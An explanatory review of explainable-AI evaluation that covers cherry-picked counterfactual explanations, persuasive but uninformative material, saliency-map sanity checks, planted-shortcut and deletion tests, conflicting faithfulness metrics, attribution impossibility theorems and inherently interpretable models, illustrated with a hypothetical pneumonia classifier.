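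Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how well an outsider could catch a provider that selects what to disclose. They begin with a fictional loan applicant, Alice, whom a model has rejected. Bob, who runs the model, tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given the second explanation, which changes one feature instead of two.

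Their definition of cherry-picking builds on this broken promise. The explanation specification states which models and methods the provider may use and how it ranks the results. Running every permitted method on every permitted model gives the set of candidates for an applicant x. An explanation e is cherry-picked if it is not at the top of the ranking:

rankₓ(e) > 1

The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a provider who shows the second-best explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. It also requires a rule for ranking explanations. A hopeful radiologist who never settled on a rule hasn't broken one, but nobody can check the choice of explanation.

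The weakness is that the provider can look at the candidates first and announce the rule afterwards. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", and illustrate it with five counterfactuals for a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are the two that matter:

| Change that would have secured the loan | Features changed | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 more income, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
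| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance is how far the applicant would have to move when all features are scaled from 0 to 1. Ranking explanations by the fewest features changed puts the one that reveals the role of gender first, while ranking by the shortest distance puts the other first. Both rules are common and easy to defend, so a provider could hide the role of gender simply by claiming that it had always used distance.

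Using a standard dataset about people's incomes, Hinns and colleagues then asked what an auditor could detect when a provider avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. The answer depends on how much the auditor can see.

With full access, the auditor has the code, the model, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule, and can rerun everything. When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor found explanations in the first ten cases that were not the best available. When the provider claimed to rank by the number of changed features, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first ten cases, because many explanations tied and the provider could choose among them. Eight of the first 100 cases did show a discrepancy. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten cases at random would find none about 40% of the time.

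Hinns and colleagues considered an auditor with partial access, who does not know the random seeds and compares the average quality of explanations instead. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, although a provider that rules out some features would be expected to need more changes elsewhere. The software stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so luck and the narrower search can more than offset the extra changes the restriction would require. In such cases, the auditor could not tell a provider that avoided the sensitive features from an honest one with a different seed.

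An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking unless something limits the models and methods the provider might have used, because for any explanation, some conceivable model and method would have ranked it first. The auditor has a chance only if the provider has committed to something that the explanations contradict. For example, a provider might claim to use a linear model, while its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. A linear model that scores income and gender separately cannot give income opposite effects for men and women.

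These results show that a provider could cherry-pick and probably avoid detection, but not that providers actually do this. Even with full access, a rerun cannot reveal methods that the provider tried but didn't disclose. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more weight on fixing the specification in advance than on detecting cherry-picking later. They studied counterfactuals, but a provider could choose among heat maps in the same way.

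### More material and more trust

A provider can also win people over with information that is true but useless. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a crude model that predicted Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

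Correll and colleagues randomly assigned 83 online participants to three groups and asked each participant to judge whether eight candidates would pass an exam. One group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the computer scientists who had built the model. Another 27 also saw statistics on its accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The researchers had deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed this, and showed the similar candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions for them.

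Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when doing so led to an error (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw least. The group that saw least rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while both groups with more material rated it at 4.8. Differences in perceived gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not significant. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw least raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. No one worked out exactly what the model did.

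The groups were small, and none of the participants saw a heat map. Those who saw everything got more material and also different kinds of it, so we can't tell whether the quantity persuaded them or a particular item, such as the profiles of similar candidates. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that a provider can raise support for a discriminatory model by choosing which true information to show.

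More explanation does not always have this effect. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts who looked at charts explaining loan decisions, including some that showed SHAP and LIME scores. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. The two results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the material shows what the model relies on. But Kaufman and colleagues also found that changing a chart's design could make people see less bias in the same model and trust it more, and a provider could choose between designs as easily as between explanation methods.

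Correll and colleagues connect their result to the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI), which they describe as a tendency to judge a model by the quality of its explanation. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) originally used the term more narrowly, in *Explanations considered harmful*, for cases in which a bad explanation makes people reject good advice. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. When the chatbot was right, students did significantly worse if its explanation was irrelevant to the puzzle than if it was sound. They were not significantly less confident, so they probably did not notice the problem. The sound and irrelevant explanations came with different puzzles, which may account for some of the difference in performance, and Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory.

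They call the opposite error, in which a good explanation makes people accept bad advice, the "white-box paradox". The Trust Junk result is closer to that. The original halo effect matters here because it gives developers a respectable motive for selecting explanations that look right. If an ugly map makes doctors reject correct predictions, replacing it with a more sensible one will prevent some mistakes, but it will also remove the warning when the prediction is wrong.

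### When a specialist's judgement is good evidence

Radiologists may object that knowing what pneumonia looks like qualifies them to judge a map. In the calculation with a single map, they are right. Belief rose from 0.50 to 0.73 only because the reviewer could recognise a sensible map. Expertise is even more useful for spotting a bad map, because with the same invented numbers an odd-looking one lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.22.

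But this depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, which medical knowledge does not guarantee. The method has to respond to what the model does. A program that only traced the edges of the lungs would produce a sensible map for a sound model and a shortcut model alike, and belief would stay at 0.50. The shortcut also has to lie somewhere a specialist would find suspicious, such as the metal marker in the corner, and not in a difference in film grain across the lungs. Finally, the reviewer must either choose the map before seeing it or count the maps that failed.

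The reasoning becomes circular when plausibility is also the reason for trusting the method. Suppose a developer compares several methods, judges Grad-CAM the most accurate because its maps fall on the lungs, and then presents those maps as proof that the model uses the lungs, although the developer already assumed this when choosing the method. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. When a model works in a strange way, a developer who scores methods by plausibility will therefore give a low score to a method that shows this correctly.

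People also accept individual predictions because the maps look plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses the term "validity assumption" for the belief that a plausible explanation points to a conclusion that is probably true. That assumption is reasonable for an honest colleague, but for a model it has to be checked. In earlier work on brain and knee scans, the same researchers found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions for the methods they examined. Using another measure, on brain tumours, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between a map's plausibility and the quality of the prediction. A hospital could run the same check on old films with known diagnoses. If plausible maps accompany wrong predictions about as often as right ones, a plausible map gives a radiologist no extra reason to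 accept the next prediction.

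## Tests that can rule an explanation out

Viewers can disagree about whether a saliency map looks right, so researchers have devised tests whose results do not depend on the viewer. Each test can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong in a way the test cannot detect.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts against the explanation | What a pass leaves open |
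|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Scrambles the model's weights and makes the map again | The map barely changes | Whether the map is accurate, since pure noise also changes |
| Overlap | Compares the map with an expert's outline | The map marks somewhere else, though the model may be at fault | Whether the model used what the expert would use |
| Planted shortcut | Trains a model to rely on a false cue | The map misses the cue, or marks it for a model that ignores it | Whether the method reveals shortcuts that nobody planted |
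| Deletion | Removes the highest-scoring features | The output hardly falls | Whether damage to the image caused the fall |
| Direct question | Changes one suspected cue and runs the model again | The output moves although the explanation gave the cue no weight | Every cue that nobody thought to change |

### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a trained network and replaced its weights, which store everything it has learned, with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down, making the maps again after each step. Once all the weights are random, a map that still looks the same cannot have depended on the network's training. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks can memorise their training images but learn nothing about how images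 relate to labels, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed the test. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The failing maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

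After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of a bird, but the signs of the scores had changed so much that their correlation with the original scores was about zero. The shape stayed visible largely because the method multiplies gradients by values from the image itself. Anyone comparing the maps by eye could have missed the change in the scores.

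Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest X-rays. They judged eight methods on four criteria: how well the maps overlapped with radiologists' markings, whether they changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, whether a second network of the same design gave similar maps, and whether one of a different design did. Every method failed at least one. XRAI matched the markings best, so a hospital choosing by overlap alone would have picked it, but its maps changed too little under randomisation.

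Guided Backprop passed this time, perhaps because of how Arun and colleagues defined a pass. They required the maps from before and after scrambling to be less alike than randomly paired maps from the test set. Chest X-rays look rather similar, so that standard may be lenient for some methods. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backprop also passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

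Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless map can score almost perfectly. The usual measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change in the test. Gradient maps of deep networks are also noisy, which helps explain their good scores.

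A faithful map may also change little when some of the network's weights are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map even when the top layers are scrambled. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop was much better than the plain gradient at identifying which parts of an image changed the output when covered. They accept that maps should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

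Developers still use the test on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that after full randomisation, the regions its method selected overlapped with the original ones in only 4% of their combined area. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP produced almost identical maps, with a rank correlation of about 1.00, after the researchers scrambled the last three layers. The argument about lower layers could explain some similarity, but hardly this much.

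### Comparing the map with an expert's outline

For an overlap test, radiologists first outline a finding on each film. A strict measure divides the area shared by the saliency map and the outline by the total area the two cover together. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the map's highest point falls inside the outline.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on ten chest X-ray findings. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but it fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

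When a saliency map overlaps poorly with the finding, the method may have marked the wrong place even though the model used the finding, or it may have correctly shown that the model used something else.

Overlap with radiologists' markings measures plausibility, and good overlap does not require a model. Arun and colleagues averaged radiologists' pneumonia markings from the training and validation films into one picture and used it for every patient. This picture scored 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than seven of the eight saliency methods. The eighth, XRAI, scored 0.519.

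More accurate models do not necessarily give saliency maps that overlap better with experts' outlines. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five explanation methods on 11 image models of different sizes. On pneumothorax films, most of the models ranked a diseased film above a healthy one more than 80% of the time, yet only 0.9% to 3.3% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the experts' outlines. The outlines covered 1.4% of the image on average, so pixels picked at random would have done about as well as many of the maps. The models may have relied on cues outside the outlines, but the researchers also caution that with such small targets, a slight misplacement can ruin the score.

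Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined whether sensible-looking maps accompany correct decisions. They trained two classifiers on films from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Grad-CAM's hit rate on the Stanford films was at most 57.5%, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test for both classifiers.

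The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and used this to separate correct positive findings from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the measure scored 0.484 for one classifier at the original hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. Adding it to the model's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding it made detection worse, because concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi. The chest is a large area, so the measure would not detect that a map had marked the wrong part of the lung. A radiologist reading the map closely might do better.

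### Planting a shortcut

A tester can tell whether an explanation is right only if they know what the model relied on, and one way to know is to train the model to rely on a chosen feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age. They did the same with stripes and with a blurred background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

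To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images without it and measured how often the network's answer switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

On images with the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it generally highlighted it. Unfortunately, the maps of clean networks did so too. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag, first for the network that relied on the tag and then for the clean one:

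| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad gave almost the same score whether or not the network used the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient method matched the tag more closely for the network that did not use it. Some of the resemblance may come from areas that are dark in both pictures, but a highlighted tag is still weak evidence that a model relies on it. The blur was even harder to detect than the tag, and no method revealed it reliably.

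A reviewer who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. The researchers compared maps from shortcut and clean networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not lead anyone to suspect the shortcut. The maps did differ on hand X-rays, where the similarity for three of the four methods was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. But a hospital normally has no clean model for comparison, and a difference between maps would not identify the tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing shortcut and clean models.

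The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that used a shortcut, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people hesitate without leading them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and saw results from TCAV. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user defines, so someone has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can test for it.

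Real models may rely on a cue only partly, so *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog images that carried a planted patch. As the share rose, the classifier mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, which gives a graded scale for judging explanations. Planted cues are usually visible, but real ones may not be. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray even though people cannot see how. Their method uses correlations between attribution rankings to locate possible shortcuts, rather than relying on someone to inspect maps one at a time.

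### Deleting the highest-scoring features

If a map correctly marks the most important pixels, deleting them should lower the output more than deleting others. But a film with holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels had little to do with the original prediction. Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with patches from a blurred copy of the image. The result looks more natural but is still not a real film.

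Hooker and colleagues proposed another test, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies. It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. These classifiers have been trained on damaged images, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels held useful information. But the new classifiers are not the model that needed explaining. If the marker and the opacity always appear together, a map may correctly show that the original model used the marker. After the marker is deleted, a new classifier can learn from the opacity and lose no accuracy, so the map fails the test even though it is correct.

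### Why faithfulness scores disagree

A tester can delete the part that an explanation names or delete everything else. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare scores based on each:

comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output without the named part

sufficiency = output for the full input − output with only the named part

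A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a pneumonia model gives a film 0.9, and it responds to the marker mainly in combination with the film's grain. One explanation names the cloudy patch and another names the marker, with these invented results:

| Named part | Output without it | Output with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
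|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The marker scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the output more, while the cloudy patch scores better on sufficiency because it produces a higher output by itself. Both calculations are correct, and a developer could make either explanation look more faithful by reporting only the measure on which it scores better.

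Shanklin and colleagues add a third score, infidelity, which is the mean squared error when predicting changes in the output from an attribution. They prove that any two of the three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Metrics for judging explanations also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that metrics disagreed on tabular data, leaving users unsure which explanation to choose. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found the same problem with written explanations. Two metrics gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four language models.

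Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements need not be measurement errors. The concept of faithfulness does not specify which inputs to compare, which responses count in an explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. The intended use has to settle these choices. In the example, a hospital that wants to know what would happen without the marker has a reason to prefer comprehensiveness. If a developer makes these choices after seeing the scores, doing so is no better than picking the map that looks right.

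### What attributions cannot settle

Some attribution methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to make testing less necessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two popular guarantees do not help with a question that reviewers often have, namely how the output would respond if a feature changed. Their main theorem has four conditions:

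- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear, so if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The model belongs to a family rich enough to include functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.
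- The features vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Under all four, any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from the attribution alone satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest chance, among models that have a behaviour, of detecting it. Specificity is the lowest chance, among models that lack the behaviour, of not reporting it. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better trade-off.

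Suppose two models each use one feature, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. Both models output 0 at the baseline. The first model's output rises steadily to 1 at the patient's value. The second's rises to 2 halfway, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 1 at the patient's value. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet a small increase above the patient's value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

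The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether a feature mattered locally. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image result is weaker evidence about heat maps than it seems, because the researchers tested single pixels, while a radiologist looks at whole regions.

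The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change. Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a faithful ranking must change with the model. Treating correlated features as tied would keep the ranking stable, but it would no longer show which of them matters more.

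### Changing the cue and running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output, one can change it at random n times and see whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. They prove that this gives no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability:

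1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and the researchers estimate that ten pixels would need about 20,000 runs.

A hospital marker is easier to test because the tester can add or remove all of it. The tester could paint it out of some films and paste it onto films of healthy lungs. The healthy films are needed because, if either the opacity or the marker can raise the model's output, removing the marker from a film with an opacity may change little. If the output rises when the marker is added to healthy films, the model responds to the marker, whatever the heat map shows. If the output doesn't rise, that result applies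 only to this marker on these films.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs of disease in the lungs. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this reliance because the test images often contain the same correlation as the training images.

More complicated edits need a generative model. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built RoentMod, a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray, and used it on normal X-rays to test four existing models. Adding one disease also changed all four models' predictions for the other diseases. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. The researchers conclude that the models probably use signs of one disease as a shortcut to others.

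The edits were not clean enough to prove this in every case. For most other diseases the tool was supposed to add, an enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the edited films, and for fluid it appeared in 92%. A model that then raised its prediction for an enlarged heart may have been right. The tool may also leave traces that people cannot see. Running it on the same films without adding any disease would help show how much the editing itself affects the model's output.

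When editing is difficult, testers can sort real films by whether they show the suspected cue. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, which a model can use as a shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier scored 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap is a strong warning that the classifier may do worse on untreated patients, who don't yet have drains. It does not prove that the drain caused the difference, because treated patients' films may differ in other ways. Removing only the drain from a film and running the classifier again would test that directly.

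## Rules for reporting explanations, and alternatives to relying on them

A hospital may run every one of these tests on its pneumonia classifier and still have two explanations left, one that attributes the prediction entirely to the opacity and one that divides it between the opacity and the marker. Reporting rules can't settle the choice between them, but they can make it harder for a developer to pick the more flattering one afterwards, and they let readers see how much the result depended on the developer's choices.

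### Committing before anyone sees a map

Hinns and colleagues want providers to fix the explanation specification in advance, because auditors often fail to detect cherry-picking later. For the pneumonia classifier, the specification might be SHAP over 20 regions of the film, with 1,600 background films from the general clinic, five random seeds, and the median score for each region. A sensible-looking map is then better evidence than one the developer picked from several. The commitment offers less protection if the developer already knows from trying the same settings on a similar model what they tend to produce, or if nobody outside the company holds a dated copy.

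Reviewers can commit themselves too, by writing down what they expect before they see the map. A radiologist might note that a map over the lower right lung would count for the model and that one touching the corner of the film would count against it. Without such a note, a hopeful reviewer may let borderline maps pass. A note that lists only the welcome results isn't enough, because it doesn't commit the reviewer to counting any map against the model. Even a complete note doesn't narrow the interpretability gap.

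### Running the explanation again and showing the range

If the German loan applicant had seen only one SHAP run, they might have acted on a feature that other runs ranked far lower. An applicant who saw how widely the feature's rank varied across runs would know not to base a plan on it.

However, reruns show only how much a result varies from noise. If every run uses the general clinic's films as background, exact calculations will all agree, and a reader might conclude that the marker's score is reliable, even though the chest ward's films would give a much lower one. A useful range therefore has to cover the baselines and methods that a competent analyst could justify, with each result labeled by the comparison it makes. Mahale's filing criterion also sets a minimum share of specifications that must agree.

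Support for these rules comes mostly from argument and computation. Hwang and colleagues and Mahale measured how repetition affects explanations, but did not measure how seeing a range of explanations affects readers. A radiologist who sees five maps might become more careful, or might settle on the one that looks right. In the closest evidence from people, Palod and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw reasons for and against, but that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians in several of the experiments recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and those in the melanoma study also chose the features that justified it. The researchers used these records to measure changes of mind and overlap, but did not compare reviewers who wrote down their expectations first with reviewers who didn't.

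### Acting when the range stays wide

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that when several explanations remain plausible, an institution should ask whether its planned action would be justified under each of them. On their view, the institution doesn't always need to know which explanation is true.

If the radiologist can see the opacity on the film, treating the patient is justified whether the classifier used the opacity, the marker or both. But letting the classifier clear films overnight with no radiologist present is reasonable only if the marker plays no part, so the hospital must rule out the marker first. It can't do that by picking the more convenient explanation or by collecting more films of the same kind. Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the limits of collecting more of the same data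 with epidemic counts, which depend on both how many people are infected and what share of infections is detected. A hundred recorded cases could mean 200 infections with half detected or 1,000 with a tenth detected, and further case counts can't distinguish the two.

Mukundan and colleagues also want assessors to set the standard of evidence before testing where they can, and to write up each claim in a "Validity Case". If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution withdraws it. If the evidence is too thin, it gathers more or narrows the use. If the evidence supports only a limited use, it limits the claim to that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution stops relying on the claim and reconsiders past decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say the instrument is a proposal that still needs testing to show whether assessors using it reach consistent decisions.

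### Models that compute through their explanations

There is a choice among explanations because someone has to construct them after training. Some researchers would rather build the model so that the explanation is a step in its calculation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes strong and moderate versions of this idea. The strong version uses models simple enough to read, such as a regression or a small decision tree, while the moderate version puts a readable component inside a deep network. Grote doubts that the strong version can match deep networks on medical images, so radiology would mostly use the moderate version.

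Grote's main case is a mammography model by Alina Barnett and colleagues (2021), which estimates whether a breast lump is likely to be cancer. Radiologists first marked the edges of lumps, pixel by pixel, on a subset of the training images, because the edge is a clue to whether a lump is malignant. The network learned a set of typical edges from these markings, and training penalised it for using anything else. Given a new image, it highlights the regions of interest, compares them with the typical edges, and estimates the probability of cancer from those comparisons. The model therefore computes its output from the highlighted regions and their resemblance to known cases, and nobody has to choose a baseline or background sample.

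Radiologists scored 0.91 on the task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote points out that nobody knows how an unconstrained network would have done on the same images, or whether doctors make fewer mistakes with this design than with heat maps. Radiologists must also still infer why the network matched two edges, because the screen shows only that one resembles the other. The network measures resemblance in its own internal numbers, so a radiologist who thinks "both are spiky" may be wrong about the basis for the match.

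Grote asks whether it matters if the highlighting is built into a network's last layers or added on top of them. It matters in one respect, because if the output passes through the highlighted regions, changing them must change the output in a known way, whereas highlighting added on top may have no such connection to the output.

### One list of concepts for every training run

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. They insert a layer of named concepts between the body of the network and the final step, which scores every token the model might output. The score of a token y is then a plain sum:

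score of y = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the residual, the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for "pneumonia" is 5.0, with 3.0 from a concept named "lung infection", 1.2 from one named "hospital records" and 0.8 from the residual. Switching off "lung infection" lowers the score by exactly 3.0, because the final step only adds the contributions and the residual. There is no such guarantee for SHAP or a gradient map.

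Steerling-8B's training addresses the baseline problem for explanations in terms of input words. The model learns by filling in text in which some tokens are masked, so masked tokens are common in its training data. When an analyst masks a word to measure how much it mattered, the model isn't reacting to an unusual input, as an image classifier may be when a grey square covers part of an image.

The researchers made the list of concepts before training. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, had another language model tag each passage, and merged about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. Every model trained by their procedure uses the same list, masking and sum. They present this as an answer to explanation multiplicity, since the terms of the explanation stay fixed even though different runs produce different weights.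 The loss in performance seems modest. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and across smaller test models the loss from the concept layer did not grow with scale.

A shared list of concepts, though, determines only which terms an explanation can use, not how much weight each one gets. Two equally accurate pneumonia classifiers could both have the concepts "opacity" and "marker" and still give opposite explanations, because one puts all its weight on the first and the other on the second. The shared list does make the classifiers easy to compare, because anyone can see where they differ. Madsen and colleagues contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which extract a dictionary of features from a trained network and can produce different dictionaries from different random seeds.

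A concept's name can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender, a problem called concept leakage. If an analyst turns the variable down, the score changes by exactly the predicted amount, so the variable passes every causal test even though its name omits the gender information. Training penalizes both leakage and a large residual, which would leave the sum exact but nearly uninformative. Someone who reads "sports" in an explanation of a hiring decision will probably supply their own meaning, much as radiologists do with a red patch.

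How well the names fit the text depends on the labelling, which was held to a loose standard. To check the pipeline, the researchers scored each tag or concept from 1 to 5 for relevance to its passage and counted 2 or higher, meaning at least minimally present, as a success. They chose this threshold to miss as little as possible. Because a language model can write a fluent label for a meaningless group, they ran a separate study with people on whether the names are recognisable. They don't claim that the whole network is understandable. The sum begins at the concept layer, and how the words of a prompt gave "lung infection" its value is as hard to trace as in any other model.

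### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who described the interpretability gap, would put the effort into validation. For the pneumonia classifier, that means measuring accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training films, reporting it separately for different patient groups, and checking it against confirmed diagnoses for as long as the model is in use. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper co-written by Ghassemi, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) likewise want experts to certify a system's performance instead of explaining the system afterwards to win users' trust. They think consistent, checkable performance can justify relying on a system without understanding its mechanism.

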